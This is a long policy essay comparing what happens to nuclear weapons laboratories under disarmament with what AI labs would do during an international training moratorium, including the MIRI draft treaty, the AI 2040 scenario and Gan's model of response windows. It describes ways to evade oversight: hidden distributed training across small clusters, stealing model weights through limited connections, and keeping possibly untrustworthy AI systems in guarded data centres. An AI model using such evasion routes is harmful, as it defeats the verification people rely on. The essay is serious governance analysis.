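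If a government stops making weapons but leaves these elements in place, the system is in what this research calls weak decline, which can be fairly easy to reverse. In strong decline, the elements themselves have decayed, and a later government would have to reinvent them. A retained laboratory would keep a disarmed state's weapons system in weak decline, because it preserves the skills and the institution. Ritchie wants governments to aim for strong decline and to build new institutions to manage it, much as the test ban came with a worldwide monitoring network. He also wants the public to see nuclear weapons as shameful, as it now sees slavery and chemical warfare.

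His main evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon lost interest in nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Officers saw fewer prospects in a nuclear career, senior posts disappeared, and by the end of the decade critics complained that nobody was really in charge of nuclear policy. Some called it "erosion by design", though the complex was starting to break down without anyone having ordered it.

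The end of nuclear testing is a more precise example. To honour Clinton's promise that it could resume tests, the United States kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts to call on. Ritchie cites a 2021 Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory report that found the country would struggle to test on schedule because the teams had scattered and most of the equipment had fallen out of use. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Ritchie therefore urges caution about claims that a disarmed state could keep a weapons complex ready for use.

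The evidence is mixed, though. The 1990s decline did not last, because the government noticed it and spent heavily to repair the laboratories. Ritchie could reply that the United States still wanted thousands of warheads, and that a country that had renounced them would be less willing to pay. That is plausible while relations stay good. If they worsened, the government might well restore funding before the last experienced designers had died. The testing example also depends on what a president wants, because only a fully instrumented test had become very hard. The Department of Energy estimated in 2017 that such a test would take two to three years, but that a simple one would take only six to ten months.

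### How the Vienna Center rates closure

Unlike the VERTIC study, the 2025 Vienna Center report includes laboratories. Mayhew and colleagues list nine steps towards disarmament and grade each by how much harder it would make rearmament, which they take to mean building ten or more weapons. For most of the later steps they also estimate the delay:

| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Estimated delay to rearmament |
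|---|---|---|
| Take warheads off missiles and aircraft | Limited | None given |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | None given |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Years, or months to a year if a pit plant is still working |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years |
| Destroy or disable pit plants | Significant | Several years |
| Dispose of weapons-usable material | Significant | At least two to five years |
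| Destroy military enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium production | Significant | About five years, less with a large civil industry |
| End investment in design laboratories | Significant | None given |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing, including civil plants | Significant | Five to ten years, perhaps longer |

Ending investment in design laboratories gets the top grade because the authors think existing expertise is critical to rearming fast. They also believe closure would send a "powerful message" that a state was serious. But it is the only step with that grade for which they give no time estimate, and they point out that the Manhattan Project produced the first bombs in about four years from almost nothing. This makes the grade hard to compare with the others. A state that closed its laboratories but kept its pits might gain much less than the table suggests.

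The report does not grade feasibility separately, but it is pessimistic about checking compliance. As long as a country has any civil nuclear research, similar work will continue in its institutes, universities and companies, and according to the report, monitoring all those budgets and projects would be "difficult and not fully reliable".

They also used interviews and an anonymous survey to gather the views of officials from three of the five recognised nuclear powers and fourteen other states. The nuclear powers wanted a binding treaty with verification for nearly every step. The one exception was the laboratories, where one of the three said a political promise to stop weapons work would be enough. Officials were also asked whether states would trust a converted weapons laboratory without international monitoring if all nuclear material was credibly in peaceful use. A slim majority of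 the states without nuclear weapons said no, as did two of the nuclear powers. The third nuclear power was unsure.

With so few respondents, one changed answer could alter the result. Still, some governments would take a laboratory's closure on trust if they could be sure of the uranium and plutonium. That is close to VERTIC's view and roughly how the inspectors came to believe South Africa.

### Closing a building and leaving the knowledge

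An inspector can confirm that a laboratory has closed, but its designers still remember their work, and copies of their codes may exist anywhere. IAEA staff in South Africa could note that the programme's software had been destroyed, but Mayhew and colleagues have no doubt that this would be much harder today. Computing power is even harder to restrict because so many civilian users need it. If a former weapons laboratory kept its supercomputer for climate research, an inspector would have to check what it was calculating, and even then the scientists could run suspicious calculations somewhere else.

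But files and computers are not much help without people who know how to use them. Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003, had bought bomb drawings and handwritten notes on making the parts. It told the IAEA that it had "no national personnel competent to evaluate the data" and would have needed the supplier's help to go further. Libya had also not produced any weapons-grade material, so it lacked more than expertise. Still, a state that breaks up its design team and trains no successors will gradually lose the people who can use its records, even if it keeps a copy of everything.

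Closure would have another advantage even if nobody forgot how to design warheads. Like the outright ban in the 1946 plan, it would make any new warhead calculations a violation, whatever their purpose. Mayhew and colleagues note that verifying the absence of an activity can be easier than verifying a limit on it, at least at a known site. Verifying its absence across a whole country is much harder, and a few dozen designers in rented offices would be very hard to find.

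They also report the argument that a government may feel less need for a secret programme if it knows it could rearm openly, so shutting its known laboratories might lead it to continue the work in secret. This could well be true of a government that feared its neighbours. But an open laboratory would also make a secret one easier to run, by training its staff and giving them an innocent reason to meet. On balance, the case for closure looks stronger where rivals close their laboratories together and the material is already under guard. A state that closes its laboratories alone while its rival still has pits in storage takes a much larger risk.

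Supporters of closure do not have to claim that it would be permanent. Ritchie borrows an illustration from MacKenzie, who imagined a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, in which nobody alive had ever driven. Libraries would still have books on motor mechanics, but for practical purposes the car would have been uninvented. Each of these losses can be partial or complete, and each would make it slower and harder to bring cars back.

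A more practical worry is that governments may refuse to sign anything they cannot undo. Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams, whom Mayhew and colleagues cite, call this the "irreversibility paradox". States insist on a way out, such as a withdrawal clause, which makes the agreement easier to reverse. Time may ease the problem, judging by the test moratorium, during which the promised ability to resume testing wore away. But one side's laboratories might lose their abilities faster than the other's, which is the danger Ford saw in "stealth disarmament".

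### Converting laboratories

Converting the laboratories to other work would give the staff something to do and governments a reason to keep paying them. After the Cold War, the American laboratories took on supercomputer development and human genome research, which used their scientists' skills but had essentially nothing to do with warheads. Mayhew and colleagues want governments to start planning now to move weapons scientists into peaceful work. An official from a state without nuclear weapons told them that the IAEA should actively recruit these scientists for verification.

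*Two Birds with One Stone* (Erwig, 2016), an undergraduate thesis, proposed only a partial conversion of the American weapons complex. Five of its eight sites would switch to climate research, paid for with money meant for new weapons, and the other three would keep maintaining the deterrent. Similarly, the American laboratories took up civilian science but never stopped designing and certifying warheads. Because both arrangements keep a weapons programme, the civilian work would give a rival no reason to feel safer.

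A full conversion would need a way to show that the weapons work had ended. South Africa set a modest precedent with its presses, which went to named industrial users and which inspectors checked on for years. Large experimental machines could be handled in the same way, with foreign scientists working on them every day. Weapons codes and test data are harder to handle. Deleting them would remove evidence that inspectors might want, as it did in South Africa, but keeping them in a sealed archive would preserve some of the ability to resume weapons work.

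Verification is the most natural new job for former designers, and the one that best preserves their skills. Cliff and colleagues note that the IAEA happened to have an experienced weapons expert on its staff when it went to South Africa, which is not always the case. But the agency relied on only one cleared employee, a check by a second country and a few added specialists. Verifying the end of the American or Russian programme would take many more people, though probably far fewer than the thousands who work at Los Alamos. A state that kept a whole laboratory open and said it was for inspection would have to explain what the rest of the staff were doing.

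## What two AI moratorium plans would do with research labs

AI companies would face a similar question as soon as a training moratorium began. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make a new model by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A halt on large training runs would stop that work and little else. The companies would still have their researchers, algorithms, existing models and chips.

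An AI lab that kept all of these could resume much faster than a weapons laboratory after disarmament, which would first need a plant to turn its designs into weapons. The AI lab could start a forbidden training run on machines that had been serving customers the day before. It might also lose its skills more slowly, because new staff could learn some of what their predecessors knew by using its existing models.

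Two groups have published detailed plans for what the labs should do during a moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop much of the labs' research as well as their large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would cause human extinction if companies built it soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which the labs keep working but do almost all of their research in public.

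### Limits on training and chips

The draft treaty measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a lab would have to show officials its code and data, and inspectors from both countries would then have to approve the run in writing at the site. Labs could do smaller runs without approval. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

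Companies were already training models above these ceilings in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The coalition would also find the world's AI chips and monitor how their owners used them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could have a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Labs could still run their existing models for customers, and officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars.

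The chip limit works by making cheating slow, which would give inspectors and informers a long time to find the chips. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need four years to perform 10^24 operations.

### Why the draft also bans research

Better algorithms would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the ceiling would match one that uses 27 times as much computation today (3 × 3 × 3). The next table extends the calculation, again assuming that the 16 chips run at half speed.

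| Years of further research | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run | FLOP needed to match today's 10^24 run | Time 16 H100s would need to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days |

After a little more than four years, a lab could use fewer than 10^22 operations to match a training run that the treaty bans today, so it would not have to tell anyone. Officials could lower the ceilings, but to keep unmonitored clusters as weak as they were at the start, they would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to less than one within three years. They would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

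Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The threefold rate may be too high for a moratorium, though, because researchers achieved it while they could test ideas in ever larger runs. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a halt slowed the yearly gain from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the 27-fold improvement would take six years instead of three. That would make a research ban less urgent, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, long enough for even the slower rate to make the limits ineffective.

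Their draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered computers or otherwise evading the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

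When American nuclear testing stopped, Clinton's safeguards promised weapons designers "exploratory" research to maintain their skills. The draft treaty would be much stricter with AI researchers, banning the nearest equivalent. Immele and Wagner thought laboratories might as well continue design studies if nobody could verify that they had stopped. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would ban AI research that is hard to monitor, because even a small hidden group might make the other limits useless.

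### What would happen to the researchers

The draft's research articles would let labs stay open. A company could keep serving its models, build specialised products and do approved safety work, but many of its researchers would have to switch to other topics.

Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with people working near the forbidden areas, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview anyone who had done restricted research, with that person's own government watching to prevent misconduct. They could also track where such people worked and station auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

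Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the work. They estimate that a few hundred people matter most, out of about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. The three American weapons laboratories employ more than six times that total. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

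The draft relies on informers to catch some of these cases. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from reporting a violation. According to the draft, people in a secret project might fear superintelligence themselves. Weapons designers have less reason to report their own side, since a hidden bomb mostly threatens other countries.

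Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. These inspections would therefore be a weak guarantee, because either government could block an inspection of its own labs, although a refusal would look suspicious and both countries would keep their own intelligence services.

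The authors cite many precedents for controlling research and researchers:

- The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American agencies forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions.
- At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments.
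- After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers, partly to control what they did.
- The Moscow science centre later paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.
- A 1992 law offered up to 750 American visas to Soviet scientists with weapons expertise.

Scher and colleagues say that such precedents show a measure is possible, not that it will work. In most of these cases the research also continued, whereas the treaty would have governments stop the work of their own best researchers. The 1946 law kept nuclear knowledge from outsiders while the government's own laboratories went on designing bombs, and the German engineers went on building rockets. Asilomar is closer, but the scientists there imposed the limits themselves and gave up only some experiments.

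Critics might also object to the powers the treaty gives governments. The paper accepts that officials could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because it may leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply depends on superintelligence being near. If it is far off, governments would gain these powers without preventing much.

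### Labs that keep working in public

*AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story. It estimates that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and describes how the United States and China could delay it until 2040. An earlier scenario from the same group, *AI 2027*, predicted a disaster. Vice President JD Vance read that scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

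*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the scenario. Alexander contributed to the scenario's text. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. Existing companies continue training models there. The governments cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap in both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause, with AI at about the level of the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

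Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would own and run their research data centres on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure the companies logged everything. Almost all code, experiments and training runs would be public, and anyone could buy time on the machines to study the latest models. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret so that nobody could copy a finished model.

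To protect the weights, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second. Alexander says stealing a model through this connection would take decades. But stealing a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take 23 days, so his claim holds only for models far larger than today's. A thief would also have to outbid other users for the connection and hide the theft in traffic that everyone could inspect.

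The supplement compares this policy with three others. Labs could work behind a security barrier and release edited reports, or they could confine researchers and auditors to the site so that no ideas leaked. Governments could also ban AI research that needs a lot of computing power. The supplement likens this ban to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, and in the scenario it lasts about six months in 2029.

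The authors, who say they are not security experts, guess that about 67 percent of new algorithmic ideas would leak under full transparency, 47 percent under edited reports and 14 percent under confinement. They still prefer transparency, because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only company staff and a few officials could see the evidence, the officials would have to rely on advice from the companies they regulated.

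At present, a company that finds a better algorithm gains an advantage over its competitors, so they all race to find one. Publishing discoveries to everyone at once would remove much of that advantage. The governments would also directly limit how fast companies improved their algorithms.

The next table compares the two plans:

| | Scher and colleagues | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Labs train none above 10^24 FLOP, except for approved purposes | Labs train models up to a rising limit, then pause in the mid-2030s |
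| Research on algorithms | Governments ban or supervise it | Labs publish it, and governments slow it and may ban particular methods |
| Who watches | Inspectors, auditors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | American and Chinese auditors, and the public |
| Existing models | Customers go on using them | Customers go on using them, and they help with research |
| When work resumes | When experts agree that alignment works, perhaps after decades | Around 2040, if alignment has succeeded |

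### Publishing dangerous ideas or banning them

The plans differ most over algorithms. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research might lead someone to publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which no control over data centres would help. The reader wanted the law to treat AI knowledge somewhat as it treats nuclear secrets. Only researchers with security clearances would have access to it, and the United States and China would each keep officials permanently in the other's labs. The reader thought it would be even better to dissolve the labs and make it illegal to train new researchers.

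One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to a stricter plan if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. The author also said a full halt, which the scenario calls "Plan S", "might even be better than Plan A".

Another participant pointed out a problem with two governments sharing a secret. If inspectors from both countries learned of a very efficient method, each government could use it in a hidden project, and neither could be sure that the other had not. Scher and colleagues would try to avoid this by preventing anyone from finding the method. That is the best solution if the ban works. If it fails, someone already breaking the rules will probably make the discovery, and labs that obeyed the ban would have no comparable work.

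Transparency has drawbacks inside the labs too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* says companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish every result. It also predicts that leading companies and much of the American government would dislike sharing their best ideas with competitors and with China.

A ban seems safer than openness if a few published ideas could make small computers dangerous, and less safe if progress will keep depending on huge data centres. Nobody knows which is true. Openness is harder to reverse, because a government can lift a ban later but cannot withdraw an algorithm once it has been published.

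### Who decides what a lab may train

In the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic complains that the scenario gives the governments no procedure for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the work, but Chinese regulators don't. The president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic doubts that either country would accept such an arrangement when each could also cripple the other's data centres, and thinks it gives little reason to expect wise decisions.

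One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. The author thought research transparency would be a large improvement on the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a decision procedure, but its outcome may be similar. The two council members must agree on any new decision. If they disagree, the existing rules stand, and banned lab work stays banned until both governments want to allow it. Under *AI 2040*, a lab could presumably continue disputed work until somebody stopped it. The treaty is therefore more cautious when governments disagree, though a country that wanted its labs back at work might leave rather than wait for the other's consent.

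The critic also doubted that China would agree to such an invasive deal, since its models were perhaps only eight months behind American ones and it led in many other industries. The author conceded that China would have less reason to join if it caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to do so.

Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's website, questioned whether the labs would still be private by then. If politicians came to believe that superintelligence was near and as dangerous as the authors think, they would probably take the labs over. A nationalised lab would look much more like Los Alamos, and a foreign government might find it harder to believe that the lab's research was commercial.

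### When the labs could resume

Under either plan, AI labs would have future work to prepare for, because a successful moratorium ends with people building more capable AI safely. Successful nuclear disarmament would permanently end the need for weapons designers, except perhaps as inspectors. The prospect of building more capable AI therefore gives AI researchers a better reason to stay than weapons designers have, and governments a better reason to pay them. It also gives the labs an interest in announcing that the safety problems are solved.

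Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their limits. Alignment researchers would need years of success solving problems, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to carry out development. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The old labs might have no part in that project, and many of their staff would have retired after decades of halted research.

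The conditions may be hard to meet while the halt lasts. Researchers could show that their methods worked on existing models and on small new ones, but a sceptic could always say that stronger models would behave differently. *AI 2040* would address this by building AI systems as capable as top human experts, keeping them in guarded data centres in case they were untrustworthy, and having them do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on such systems an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early versions may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that people may be unable to control them.

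Alexander argues against a very long halt because the agreement would probably collapse before anyone had made use of it. He points out that New START expired in 2026 and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He also reports an estimate that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might fail, but they want it to allow for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be and leaders could shorten the halt later.

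The 2040 date is a guess. In the scenario, governments hand some powers to AI, including a veto over the launch of nuclear weapons, once they are very sure that it is aligned. Astral Codex Ten says that if AI systems then asked to have until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should agree. A lab working towards 2040 would therefore need to keep its staff and funding through delays of unknown length. It would still have plenty of work, because customers would be using its models and outside researchers would be working on its machines.

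## Whether retained AI labs would reassure or alarm a rival

A lab that keeps its staff and chips busy through a years-long moratorium can leave the agreement quickly. Its own government would see this ability as a hedge, but a rival might see it as preparation for breakout. Strategists have had the same dispute about weapons laboratories, but an AI lab would give a rival less time to react.

### The case for reassurance

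A government that could restart its labs within weeks takes less risk by joining a moratorium, because it could resume training before a cheating rival got far ahead. A rival that expects this has less reason to cheat.

AI companies have a similar concern. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They feared that someone would use the pause to "jump ahead in secret", because whoever kept training could take the lead and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A company with that fear will probably be more willing to pause if it knows it can resume training.

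The labs would also do the safety research that is the main reason for a halt. If governments closed the labs, they would gain time to solve alignment but lose many of the people who could do that work.

Lab researchers might also recognise a violation that other inspectors would miss. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a gap in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft exempted clusters of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring, so a cheater could spread thousands of chips over many small sites and train one model across them through ordinary internet connections. The draft banned such training, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a larger project.

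The researcher who studied the problem built a simulator of such training and proposed a second limit, on the memory in each unregistered cluster. This limit would nearly double the cheater's costs and force the cheater to use five times as many sites. Finding the gap took detailed knowledge of how companies train models. But the researcher worked for a policy group, so the example is better evidence for keeping experts than for keeping whole labs.

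### The case for alarm

A rival could reasonably worry that permitted research would shorten the time needed to build a more powerful model in secret. Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, worked on the safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of that gap in a week, while the Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

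The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the agents designed all the experiments, and a lab could have similar agents work on making training cheaper. In a separate test, a Claude model made the code for training a small model run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same code run four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating this as a real-world gain in training speed, but it might still worry a foreign government.

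Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research by monitoring the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought measurements such as power consumption would probably not reveal what chips were doing if a government was determined to deceive. Inspectors could learn more by rerunning part of a lab's declared work, but they would need a data centre that both countries trusted to keep secrets.

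Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could then run models for customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would suit a lab that only served customers. A lab doing safety research could still train small models within one group, and inspectors would have to judge what those experiments were for. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development.

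The amount of computing a project uses is a rough clue to whether it is safety research. Anthropic has noted that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An inspector could question a "safety" project that used a large share of a lab's chips. This would do little to stop small experiments on better algorithms, which could make a later dash to train a leading model much shorter.

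Letting both countries keep their labs under the same rules would also protect them unequally if the moratorium collapsed. If American labs had better models and more chips when the halt began, they would probably win any race that followed. Chinese officials might then conclude that keeping their own labs would only delay their loss.

### Gan's model of the time to respond

How well the ability to resume deters cheating depends on the response window, the time a party has to act on a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate this window and how it changes during a pause. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop capabilities research but continue safety research, and the follower then considers a secret advance.

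The follower can progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. Call the speed of the follower's own research *a*, the gap in capability *G*, and the share that diffusion closes each month *δ*. If *a* stays constant and the leader stands still, the follower catches up after

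T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose diffusion closes 13 percent of the gap a month and at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research. The follower then needs ln(5)/0.13, or a little over 12 months. At its initial speed it would have needed only about six. Gan's full version, in which research accelerates as models improve, also gives 12 months at the start of the pause.

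Gan assumes, however, that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, whatever the labs do, and that this doubles research capacity every year. The gap looks the same because nobody's models improve, but a follower that cheats later has more chips. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and to 5.74 months after two.

Gan then asks when cheating would pay. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, and the one that goes on waiting gets 0.6. If the rival detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own labs, and both end up in the race. Writing *p* for the chance of timely detection, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

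2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p).

This requires *p* to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is about 0.383, so halving the window doubles the amount of monitoring required.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest window that still allows cooperation, which Gan calls the critical window, is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

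| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would prefer racing, which is worth 1.0, to paying for enough monitoring, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed since the first day.

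The date moves a good deal when Gan changes his inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its labs | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
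| The leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. To model this, Gan lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which makes complying more valuable and cheating less tempting. This is the model's best support for keeping labs at work, but it depends on inspectors being able to verify what the labs are doing.

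With cheaper monitoring, cooperation doesn't break down in month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. By then, a cheater couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart, so the calculation no longer applies.

The row on control supports the case for alarm. A follower that expects to do badly in a race gains less from agreeing to avoid one, because the agreement also preserves the leader's advantage. A successful breakout therefore looks more attractive to the follower.

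### What the numbers depend on

Gan assumes the payoffs for survival and for control of AI, and says no evidence guides them. He also chose the cost of monitoring. The months in both tables are therefore illustrative. The finding that the window shrinks requires only that computing power keeps growing while the models stay frozen.

He also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first after it restarts. So the result applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack before its rival caught up.

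Deterrence in this model also leaves a large risk. At the lowest level of monitoring that makes compliance worthwhile, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if the two countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start, a secret advance would succeed about half the time. A government that fears a single successful breakout would want those odds to be far lower.

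The threat to resume must also be credible, and it becomes less credible the more dangerous a government believes AI to be. In the main example it is credible, because a country gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower get ahead than join the race, so its labs don't deter the follower. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

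Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses up but leaves out the risk that it reveals something the inspector's country could exploit. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security.

This problem arose in a recent inspection of an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had invited METR, an American evaluation group, to inspect it. Chinese inspectors would want to see the same evidence, and Anthropic would have much more reason to hide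 it from them.

The model also can't show whether governments should keep the labs, because both countries keep them throughout. The closest equivalent to closing them is a longer delay before restarting. On the first day, the window is 12 months and the critical window is 6.89 months, so cooperation would fail immediately if only the leader closed its labs and it needed more than about five months to reopen them. If both countries closed their labs, the cheater would also have to rebuild first, so equal delays would roughly cancel, much as equal lead times did for Arden and Borland.

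Governments might also stop computing power from growing, since both plans for a moratorium would control the supply of chips. With a fixed supply, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months or a little more. But better algorithms would have much the same effect as more chips. The computing power from Gan's chips quadruples each year, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If retained labs kept improving algorithms at that rate, the catch-up time would shrink almost as fast as it would without limits on chips.

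Unused chips create a further risk when an agreement ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a single lab that restarts after a pause with more computing power and passes each later level of capability faster. The paper cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that this could produce a very rapid takeoff. Labs that had stayed ready could use the extra chips at once.

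### Setting a pause by breakout time

Negotiators could choose the response window first and then decide what labs may keep. A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, borrowed this approach from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The proposed AI pause was meant to keep any skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years from building AI that could improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

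The reason for this margin is that AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. A better model helps researchers build its successor, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich the next one. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may therefore take less time than the fifth before it. An estimated three years could turn out to be one, which is meant to be enough time for governments to react.

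Officials could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. As an illustration, the author suggested that a pause with OpenAI's GPT-6 and a given number of chips might be as safe as one with an older Anthropic model and twice as many chips. If someone published a more efficient training method during the pause, officials could lower the limits again.

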